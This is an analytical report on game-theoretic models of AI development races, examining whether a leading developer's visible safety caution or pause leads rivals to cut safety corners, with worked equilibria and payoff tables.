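# Cutting safety corners to overtake an observably cautious AI rival

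## What a rival's visible caution reveals, and what it means for caution to backfire

Companies and states that develop advanced AI compete to be first, and each must decide how much speed to give up for safety. Researchers who model this competition call it an AI race. One question they study is how a developer responds when it can see its rival taking precautions. The developer may slow down too, or it may treat the rival's delay as a chance to get ahead.

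Suppose the leader, the developer ahead in capability, could release its new system on 1 March. The follower plans three months of safety tests and a release on 1 July. Skipping every test would only bring its release forward to 1 April, so it still would not release first. Then the leader announces that it will hold its system back until 1 June for more testing. The follower can now release first by cutting its own tests by a little over a month.

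Real announcements give rivals this kind of information. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the launch had been a week away and said he had no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). In August 2026 the company paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, its rival Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were solid enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release timelines as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's statement was not a reaction to the pause,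 since it came first, but each company could see roughly what pace the other meant to keep.

### Terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The decision-makers are called players, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing its choice alone. All the players may still be worse off than if they changed their choices together.

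In a simultaneous game, the players choose without seeing each other's choices, so each acts on a forecast. In a sequential game, one player sees the other's move before replying. Visible caution makes a race sequential, at least in part. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes the standard way to solve sequential games, backward induction, which finds the best last move in every case, takes those moves as given, and then works back to the move before. A leader that reasons this way sets its testing schedule with the follower's reply in mind. Dynamic games run over many periods and the players' positions shift, so a side can stop, catch up or start again.

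Races with a shared catastrophe need one more quantity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a team a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI first and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds first, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. (They leave aside teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster.)

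### How models put a price on safety

A side's safety level is usually the probability that its system causes no disaster if that side wins. The safety–speed tradeoff is the amount of progress it gives up for each unit of added safety, which researchers model in quite different ways. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety level from its capability, and the team with the highest score wins. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers split their spending between safety and performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft about rival states, assumes that what a state gives up for safety is mostly time. Each period, a state either waits until it understands the technology better or uses it now. If it goes ahead, it can build the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands.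 In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a fixed rate and sets something like a speed limit, which firms can keep to or exceed.

How much a follower gains from a leader's delay depends on how safety trades off against speed in the model. If safety is subtracted from the leader's score, extra safety lowers that score by a definite amount, so the follower knows exactly how much safety it must give up to pass. If safety and speed share a budget, extra safety only makes the leader less likely to arrive first. If safety comes from waiting, a delay also gives the follower time it can use to learn to be safe.

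### A budget split between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget of resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down.

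Their main result is that when the industry's total resources are fixed but divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and carries a higher risk of doom once it arrives. A simpler calculation by Armstrong and colleagues gives part of the intuition. A team that gives up a little safety raises the risk of disaster only if it wins, and each of *n* evenly matched teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A firm's own safety spending therefore matters to it less often when it has more rivals.

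The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. Invented figures show how that can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the risk of doom is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while letting someone else win is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, because a bystander faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Dziuda explains the firms' choice in an account of the paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of its authors work: since others are racing regardless, "they may as well participate".

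Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. The Harris School's account suggests that extra resources lower the risk when there are few firms, because they can leave room for more safety work alongside capability work. A cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

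If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors are predicted to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Much depends on the commitment being convincing, which it isn't if the firm can quietly resume full speed. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms.

These results are specific to this set-up. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, adding players makes the competition less reckless, so the same economist has found opposite effects of adding players in two models.

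### Why seeing caution pulls both ways

One effect of visible caution is to make overtaking easier, as the dates in the opening example show. Before the announcement, no amount of corner-cutting would have put the follower in front, but afterwards five weeks' worth would be enough.

The other effect works on how much the follower wants to win. With the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that wins with safety level *s*F can expect *s*F. If it loses to a leader with safety level *s*L, it can expect *s*L(1 − *e*), because the leader's system may also fail. Its gain from winning is the difference:

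*s*F − *s*L(1 − *e*)

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the follower's safety level is 0.8. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 to the follower against a careless leader with a safety level of 0.6. Against a careful leader at 0.95, it is worth 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.325, about a third less. At zero enmity, the follower would rather lose to the careful leader than win with its own riskier system (0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15). At full enmity, the leader's safety level drops out of the formula, so the leader's caution only makes it easier to overtake.

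### Complements and substitutes

*Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, calls firms' strategies strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises what its competitors gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. In a race, aggression means speed at the expense of safety, so caution is a complement if one side's caution makes the other want to be more cautious, and a substitute if it makes the other want to be less cautious. The paper also shows that price competition and quantity competition can each produce either pattern. Knowing the type of industry therefore isn't enough to tell which pattern holds, and there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

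Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) derive both patterns from one model in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. An early release shows for certain whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm can withdraw it after paying for the harm it is liable for. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

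The table applies their formulas to example numbers to show how the pattern flips. It gives one firm's expected payoff when the chance of an unsafe system is 30%, the liability is three times the profit that a safe system earns a monopolist in one period, and the two periods are equally important. The firms' systems are assumed to be so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The two halves of the table differ only in the quality of the tests and the early firm's later market share.

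| Conditions in the model of Choi and colleagues | This firm's choice | Rival releases early | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests; early firm keeps 75% of the market | Release early | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| | Test first | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Tests catch 75% of unsafe systems; early firm keeps 60% | Release early | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | Test first | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With perfect tests, caution is a strategic complement, meaning each firm does best to match its rival. If the rival releases early, the firm does best to release early too, because the two split the expected first-period loss and a late entrant would get only a quarter of the market. If the rival tests first, the firm does better to test as well. Both firms releasing early and both testing are Nash equilibria, but both firms prefer the one in which they test (a payoff of 0.35 each, against 0.25).

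When tests are weaker and the prize for being early is smaller, the firms' caution is a substitute, meaning that each firm does better to be less cautious when its rival is more cautious. If the rival releases early, the firm can wait and learn from that release whether their shared design is safe. If the rival waits, the firm has no release to learn from and the tests miss a quarter of unsafe systems, so it does better to release its own system and find out.

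Choi and colleagues have the firms make this first choice simultaneously, so neither sees the other's caution. If one firm could instead publicly commit to testing first, its rival would do the same in the upper half of the table. In the lower half, the rival would release early and earn 0.22, while the cautious firm would earn 0.28. The cautious firm would therefore profit from leading its rival to take the risk. The public might not benefit, because these payoffs leave out any harm beyond what the firms are liable for.

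### Three meanings of "backfire"

Caution backfires, as the term is used here, when visible caution has a worse result than the same caution would have had in secret. A worse result can mean that the cautious side loses the lead, the rival takes more risk, or the total risk of disaster rises.

In the example of the two developers, suppose the leader tests until 1 June without telling anyone. The follower still expects a release in March, runs all its tests and releases on 1 July. The leader wins, with a risk of disaster of, say, 5%.

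If the leader announces the delay, the follower might rent more computing power and finish in late May without shortening its three months of tests. The leader would then lose its lead, but nobody else would be worse off if the follower's system is just as safe.

The follower might instead cut two weeks from its tests and finish a closer second. It has taken more risk, but the leader still wins, so the total risk stays at 5% in models where only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) also count the loser's safety, and under that assumption the total would rise a little.

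If the follower cuts five weeks and wins in late May with a 15% risk, total disaster risk has tripled, and the caution has backfired in the other two senses too. Total risk can also rise without any corner-cutting. If the follower with the rented computers had been running a 10% risk all along, total risk would have risen just because the less careful side won.

Comparing visible caution with hidden caution doesn't settle whether the leader should have delayed at all. If its March release would have carried a 20% risk, delaying is safer even if the follower cuts five weeks (15%). Hiding caution also has a drawback, because a follower that wrongly believes the leader is careless has more reason to want to beat it (0.5 rather than 0.325 in the arithmetic above).

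### Seeing care and seeing capability

The best-known result about information in AI races concerns knowledge of capability rather than caution. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's, and they find the race safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. Their teams never observe one another's safety levels before choosing their own. Emery and colleagues find that rivals who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut corners. In their draft, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition only when a small lead in performance almost guarantees a win.

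None of this shows how a follower responds to precautions, and a real delay tends to reveal both caution and capability. OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic had released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, that June, and one of its executives called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A competitor reading either announcement learned that the other company was holding back and that it had a model powerful enough to hold back. If the model's power persuades the competitor that it is hopelessly behind, it may keep its own tests in place. If it already knew about the model, it learns only about the delay, which strengthens the case for cutting tests.

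## A follower that sees the leader's safety level before choosing its own

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team chooses its precautions without seeing how careful the others are. The model is simple enough to solve again by hand with a follower that sees the leader's choice first. In a close race, a leader that openly and irrevocably takes every precaution then loses, but the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 10%.

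### The original model

Each team starts with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level affects the risk of disaster. As before, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *e* for losing to a safe winner, and 0 if there is a disaster.

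The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 3, the average skill gap between two teams is 1, which is as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.3, the average gap is 0.1, and a small cut in safety is often enough to change which team wins.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues start with teams that don't know even their own. (They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.) Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a small ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If enmity is *e*, winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the better chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But lowering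 safety also reduces its payoff by ε whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams and both *e* and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is half its capability in the same two-team example. Weak teams take the most risk, because extra risk hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. The more capable of the two teams always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3.

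When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead determines the winner's safety level. The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases. The formulas hold as long as μ is small enough that even the most capable team takes some risk. For larger values, some entries use longer formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster (small μ) | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 3 |
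|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − (μ × *n*)/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Ignorance is safest throughout, but which of the other two cases is safer varies. A high-risk outcome requires every team to be weak under private knowledge, but only requires the top two to be close under public knowledge. When skill counts for a lot, as in the last column, two weak teams are rarer than two close ones, and public knowledge is twice as dangerous as private knowledge. Lower enmity favours public knowledge. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more takes no risk, and with μ at 1 this happens in a quarter of races.

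These comparisons assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a team whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the original. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* passes about 6. At that value, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

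The space race has been used to illustrate the dangerous kind of public knowledge. The United States had not made speed a priority in its satellite programme until Sputnik, in October 1957, showed that the Soviet Union was ahead. An American launch attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. The episode fits the idea that a side speeds up when it learns that its rival is just in front. It is weak evidence about how a follower responds to a leader's precautions, because the news was of a Soviet success, not a delay.

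### Why a small lead means a dangerous winner

With two teams and public capabilities, call the capability gap Δ. The follower passes the leader if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. (Ties go to the leader.) Against a leader at *s*, the cheapest way to win is therefore to choose a level just under *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

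*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ/*e*.

This is the highest safety level at which the leader can keep its lead. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. Otherwise it has to run a risk of 1 − Δ/*e*, which is larger when the race is closer.

The follower's equilibrium level is Δ/*e* − Δ, or Δ(1 − *e*)/*e*. This is exactly Δ below the leader's level, so the leader can't add any safety without losing. Without luck, the losing follower has no strict reason to choose this level, and lower levels would also be consistent with an equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues single out this level by showing that if luck plays any part, their race has only one equilibrium in pure strategies (ones without randomising), and that equilibrium approaches these leader and follower levels as luck vanishes.

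### Letting the follower look first

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* classes the model as a static game, where firms decide once and for all, unlike older models of research races, where firms watch each other's progress and respond. The sequential version below was derived for this report from the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues. It keeps their scores, payoffs and known capabilities, and changes only the timing. The leader chooses its safety level first and can't revise it, and the follower sees that level exactly before choosing its own.

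The follower makes the same calculation as before, but now it responds to a level it has seen. If the leader's safety level *s* is above Δ/*e*, the follower passes the leader by choosing a level just under *s* − Δ. If *s* is Δ/*e* or lower, passing isn't worth the risk, so the follower stays behind.

A leader that foresees this has two sensible choices. It can stop at Δ/*e* and win, which is worth Δ/*e* to it. Or it can give up the lead, in which case it wants the follower's system to be as safe as possible. Since the follower always goes just Δ lower, the leader does best to choose full safety. The follower then wins at about 1 − Δ, which is worth (1 − Δ)(1 − *e*) to the leader. The leader prefers to lose when

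(1 − Δ)(1 − *e*) > Δ/*e*.

In a close race, with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the follower chooses 0.1 if both choose at once. The leader wins, with a disaster risk of 0.8. If the leader instead visibly commits to full safety, the follower chooses just under 0.9 and wins, with a risk of about 0.1. Because disaster is much less likely, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it loses, and the follower's rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

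If the leader secretly chooses full safety while the follower keeps the safety level of 0.1 that made sense against an ordinary leader, the follower wins by far more than it needed to, and the risk is 0.9. The follower gave up 0.8 more safety than necessary because it didn't know the leader's choice.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader instead cuts its safety because it knows the follower is watching. If it chose full safety, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.7, an outcome worth only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the leader. Cutting its own safety to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 keeps the lead and is worth 0.5. The risk is then 0.5, compared with 0.3 if the leader had stayed at full safety and lost.

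The table adds a third race, where the gap is wider still.

| Gap and enmity | Both choose at once | Leader fully safe, follower sees it | Leader fully safe, follower doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.1, *e* = 0.5 | 80% (leader wins) | 10% (follower wins) | 90% (follower wins) |
| Δ = 0.3, *e* = 0.6 | 50% (leader wins) | 30% (follower wins) | 80% (follower wins) |
| Δ = 0.4, *e* = 0.5 | 20% (leader wins) | 40% (follower wins) | 60% (follower wins) |

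Visible caution can therefore cost a leader its position and still make the world safer, as it does in the first two rows. In the third row it makes the world more dangerous, because the leader could have won at a safety level of 0.8 but chooses 1 and loses to a rival at 0.6. In general, giving up the lead for full safety lowers total risk only if the gap is smaller than *e*/(1 + *e*), which is a third when enmity is 0.5. A self-interested leader would not make this mistake, but one that followed a rule of maximum safety might.

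None of the three rows shows backfire in any of its three senses. A leader that chooses full safety loses the lead whether or not the follower sees that choice, but a follower that sees it takes less risk, and total risk is lower. Secrecy worked better in the earlier example of the two developers because that follower had given up on winning and was running all its tests. In this model, the follower is just behind the leader and has already cut safety, so secrecy does not keep it cautious.

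Leaders would seldom choose to lose in this way. They prefer it only when their lead is smaller than *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*(1 − *e*)), which is never more than 0.2 and falls to zero as enmity, *e*, approaches 1. However, the ordinary race is most dangerous when leads are this narrow.

Lower enmity can help a leader with a wider lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a "windfall clause", under which developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, narrowing the difference between winning and losing. If both firms pledge half and value donated money as much as money they keep, enmity falls by half. In the race with a gap of 0.3, it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so Δ/*e* rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader can then be fully safe and still win, whether or not the follower sees its safety level.

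### When the leader can change its mind

All of this assumes the leader's choice is final. But a company that postpones a release can usually bring it forward again, and in the close race it would be tempted to. Once the follower has settled just under 0.9, the leader can retake the lead by lowering its safety level from 1 to just under 1, which more than doubles its payoff.

The follower can then respond with a cut of its own. Suppose each side cuts just enough to put its score 0.01 ahead. The leader starts at full safety, sees the follower go to 0.89, and drops to 0.98. The follower goes to 0.87, the leader to 0.96, and so on. After 39 cuts each, the leader is at 0.22. The follower could pass it again by going to 0.11, but that would be worth no more than staying behind, so it stops. The risk of disaster is then 78%, almost the 80% it would have been if the leader had never tried to be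 careful. Finer cuts would bring it to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium this way, by reducing their safety "a little bit, then a little bit more", which they call a ratchet effect. But they calculate only the equilibrium itself, so their results don't show how long the process takes or what could stop it.

Foresight might stop the slide. If the leader lets the follower keep the lead at 0.89, the leader can expect 0.445. If it fights back and the slide runs its course, it ends up with 0.22, and the follower does even worse, falling from 0.89 to 0.11. Both would do better to stop after the follower's first cut. But each further cut benefits the side that makes it if no other cut follows, and neither side can rule that out. Petrol stations that take turns undercutting each other get into a similar slide. One station eventually gives up and raises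 its price again, but a developer that has already released an under-tested system can't reverse its cut.

The danger comes from open-ended revision, in which neither side has the last word, rather than from the ability to revise itself. If the follower has to fix its level first and the leader moves last, the leader can always win by choosing a level Δ higher, or full safety if that is lower. The follower knows it can't win, so it can only make the winner safer, which it does by choosing 0.9 or more. The leader then wins at full safety, and there is no risk.

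### What the follower has to know

The follower also has to see the leader's choice accurately. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes removes the advantage of moving first. In the close race, a follower certain of the leader's full safety would attribute any odd reading to error and stay at 0.89. The leader could then drop to 0.98 without provoking a response, and win. A follower that expects this would cut further, and both safety levels would slide again, this time without either side making a visible move.

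*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. If players can randomise, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. A little uncertainty about the leader's tests therefore need not change the outcome much. But if the leader can drop its tests without leaving any trace, the follower can't rely on its announcement, and the two are in effect choosing simultaneously again.

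A follower that knows the leader's safety level but is unsure of the capability gap can't tell exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake. If the leader is fully safe, enmity is 0.5, and the follower thinks gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely, its best reply is a safety level just under 0.8. It then takes about twice the risk it would need to overtake if the gap were 0.1.

### Luck, and precautions that come in lumps

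In this model, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race because the higher score wins, however small the margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post based partly on work with Nuño Sempere, describes this as a cliff in the payoffs, where an infinitesimal loss of safety produces a finite jump in the chance of winning, so the trade always looks good. If luck also affects who wins, the chance of winning changes gradually with safety.

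The close race can also be solved using Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the probability of winning, though these results don't appear in their paper. With decisiveness set at 10, a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time. If both sides choose at once, the risk of disaster is about 58%. If the leader visibly commits to full safety, the follower's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. This is a deeper cut than in the race without luck, because a wider margin now improves the follower's odds. But the follower wins only about 69% of the time, and the total risk is about 12%. Visible caution still helps, though less than it does without luck.

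The forum post also argues that a player facing a rival many times safer than itself should move resources from capabilities into safety. This is too strong because it leaves out enmity (*e*). By the post's own formula, the advice is sure to hold only if the rival's safety level, multiplied by 1 − *e*, is higher than the player's own. At an enmity of 0.5, the rival has to be more than twice as safe. A follower with a safety level of 0.1 that discovers a leader at 1 meets that condition and should become more careful, but a follower at 0.82 does not meet it.

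The post's doubt that anyone can adjust safety so finely is better founded. No laboratory can move a millionth of a researcher's effort from one task to another, and a test programme may have only a few natural stopping points. In the close race without luck, the follower might have to choose between its full programme and a short one that leaves it with a safety level of 0.6. Against a fully safe leader it would take the short one, since 0.6 is better than the 0.5 it gets by losing. The risk would then be 40%, four times what a fine adjustment would have produced. If the short programme left it at 0.4 instead, the follower would do better to run every test and lose, and the risk would be zero. Coarse choices can therefore make the follower's response much more dangerous or remove its reason to respond. They matter most when the only options are to stop or to race, as *Are we Doomed to an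 AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes for rival states.

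## A leader that pauses and a follower that races on

Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, argue that a state that stops will lose to one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute has warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay by Roussel and colleagues from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes this. It describes their model, in which two states each either pause or race. Under some conditions the leader does best to pause even though the follower will race, an outcome they call "Subversion". The follower might have raced anyway, even though the leader's caution appears to have invited its recklessness.

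### Pausing and racing

Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. A pausing state has a safety level of 1. A racing state has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so its system causes a disaster 15% of the time if it wins. The payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues, except that a winner's advantage *W* replaces enmity and both states lose *C* in a disaster. This loss can be larger than 1, so a state may fear a disaster more than it wants to win.

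If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about who will succeed. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

With a gap of 0.3, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader's odds are 20 to 1 if both states race, and the follower wins about 4.7% of the time. If the leader pauses, the follower's odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, and its chance of winning rises to 18.2%. The pause in effect halves the leader's lead. Even so, the risk of disaster falls from 15% to about 2.7% (0.182 × 0.15), because the careful state still usually wins.

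The table gives the payoffs for *C* = 2, where a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Choices | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.763 | 0.100 | 2.7% |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.544 | −0.286 | 14.8% |
| Both race | 0.510 | −0.260 | 15% |

The only equilibrium is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, because each does better with that choice whatever the other does.

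### Four thresholds and four worlds

Against a pausing leader, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 0.047 to 0.182 but lowers the value of a win from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The follower does better by racing if 0.182 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) is more than 0.047, which is true when *C* is below about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues work out a break-even value of this kind for each state against each choice by its rival. A state pauses if *C* is at least as high as its threshold. (The labels begin with F for the leader, their "frontrunner", and L for the follower, their "laggard".)

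| Threshold | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| FC: leader, if the follower pauses | *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | −0.75 |
| FUB: leader, if the follower races | *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | −0.06 |
| LC: follower, if the leader pauses | *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 3.9 |
| LUB: follower, if the leader races | *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 17.8 |

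Both of the leader's thresholds are negative, so it pauses even if a disaster is no worse than losing. Against a racing follower, a pausing leader wins 82% of the time, and all of those wins are safe. If the leader raced too, it would win 95% of the time, but only 85% of those wins would be safe, so it would win safely 81% of the time.

Two thresholds, LC and FUB, are enough to separate the model's four "worlds".

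| | Leader would pause against a racing follower (*C* above FUB) | Leader would race against a racing follower (*C* below FUB) |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower would pause against a pausing leader (*C* above LC)** | Safe Harmony: both pause | Trust: both pausing and both racing are equilibria |
| **Follower would race against a pausing leader (*C* below LC)** | Subversion: leader pauses, follower races | Preemption: both race |

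In the example, the states are in Subversion until *C* reaches 3.9 and in Safe Harmony above that. Subversion occurs only when the gap is fairly wide, more than about 0.13 with these values of *s* and σ. That is close to the 0.15 that a state loses by pausing. At a gap of 0.1, both states race if *C* is below 2.8 and both pause if it is above 4.3. Between those values they are in Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to.

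A wider gap also makes the follower harder to dissuade from racing, since LC rises from 2.8 at a gap of 0.1 to 3.9 at 0.3. A distant follower has little chance of winning if it pauses, and racing multiplies that chance nearly fourfold. Halving *W* makes the follower easier to dissuade, lowering LC from 3.9 to 1.5, as does raising σ to 0.3, which lowers LC to 0.9.

A value of 3.9 means that, with *W* at 1, a state would choose a gamble between a safe win and a disaster over a safe loss only if the chance of disaster were below about 20%. It is hard to say whether real governments are more cautious than that. An essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points to growing concern, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But the poll doesn't measure how a government would weigh disaster against victory, and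 the essay acknowledges that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

### Does the pause cause the racing?

To find out, compare the follower's choice against a pausing leader with its choice against a racing one. The answer here is an inference from the published thresholds. Adding 1 to each of the follower's thresholds and dividing gives

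(LUB + 1)/(LC + 1) = *s*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − exp(−*B*)) = *s* × exp(*B*).

In the example, this ratio is about 3.8. Whenever it is above 1, LUB is higher than LC, so if *C* is low enough for the follower to race against a pausing leader, it is also low enough for the follower to race against a racing leader.

The ratio can fall below 1 if σ is large (above about 0.92 when *s* is 0.85). Then exp(−*B*) is greater than *s*, so 1 − exp(−*B*) is less than 1 − *s*, and LC + 1 is less than *W* × *P*. Since neither *W* nor *P* can exceed 1, LC is negative. The follower therefore pauses when the leader pauses, at any non-negative *C*, so the leader's pause does not cause racing.

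So a follower that races against a pausing leader would also have raced against a racing one. If *C* is between 3.9 and 17.8, the follower stops because the leader pauses. Pauses are complements in this model, at least as far as the states' choices go.

The follower's payoffs are less reassuring. At *C* = 2, racing gains it 0.053 against a pausing leader (0.100 rather than 0.047) but only 0.026 against a racing one, so the pause roughly doubles the gain from racing. The follower races either way, because both gains are positive and racing sacrifices nothing but safety. But if racing also required a crash programme of data centres that lowered its payoff by 0.04, the follower would race only if it expected the leader to pause.

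With that cost added, a visible pause backfires in all three senses. If the leader paused in secret and the follower expected it to race, the follower would pause too, leaving no risk of disaster and a 4.7% chance that the leader loses. If the pause is visible, the follower races, which raises the total risk to 2.7% and the leader's chance of losing to 18.2%. Pausing openly is still much safer than racing, since a racing leader would create a 14.8% risk even if the follower paused. In the example, a visible pause increases the follower's gain from racing as long as *C* is below about 3. Above that, the follower's fear of winning with an unsafe system outweighs its better odds of winning.

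### A model with no stable lone pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *D* less. A baseline country facing an accelerated rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c* when AGI arrives, even if the baseline country builds it.

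If its rival accelerates, a country gains (0.5 − *x*) × *D* by accelerating too. The cost, *c*, doesn't affect this gain because the country incurs it either way. Against a baseline rival, the gain is lower by *c*. For example, if *D* is 80 and *x* is 0.25, accelerating gains 20 against an accelerating rival and 20 − *c* against a baseline one. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate although both would prefer that neither did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, each country does best by matching the other.

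A rival's restraint therefore always makes accelerating less attractive in this model, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues it can make racing more attractive. A country that holds back alone in this model gives up the 20 and still loses *c*, but in their model a leader that pauses and wins prevents the disaster.

That difference alone doesn't make a lone pause stable. Suppose the countries incurred *c* only if an accelerated programme came first. With the same numbers, a country would hold back against an accelerating rival only if *c* exceeded 80, but the rival would stop accelerating once *c* passed about 27. The two countries would also have to be unequal, so that one stood to gain more by racing and the other stood to lose less by pausing.

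### How long a leader can pause

Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation that their game is played only once. They guess that in a dynamic version, a state would pause until pre-empting its rival was worth more to it than additional safety.

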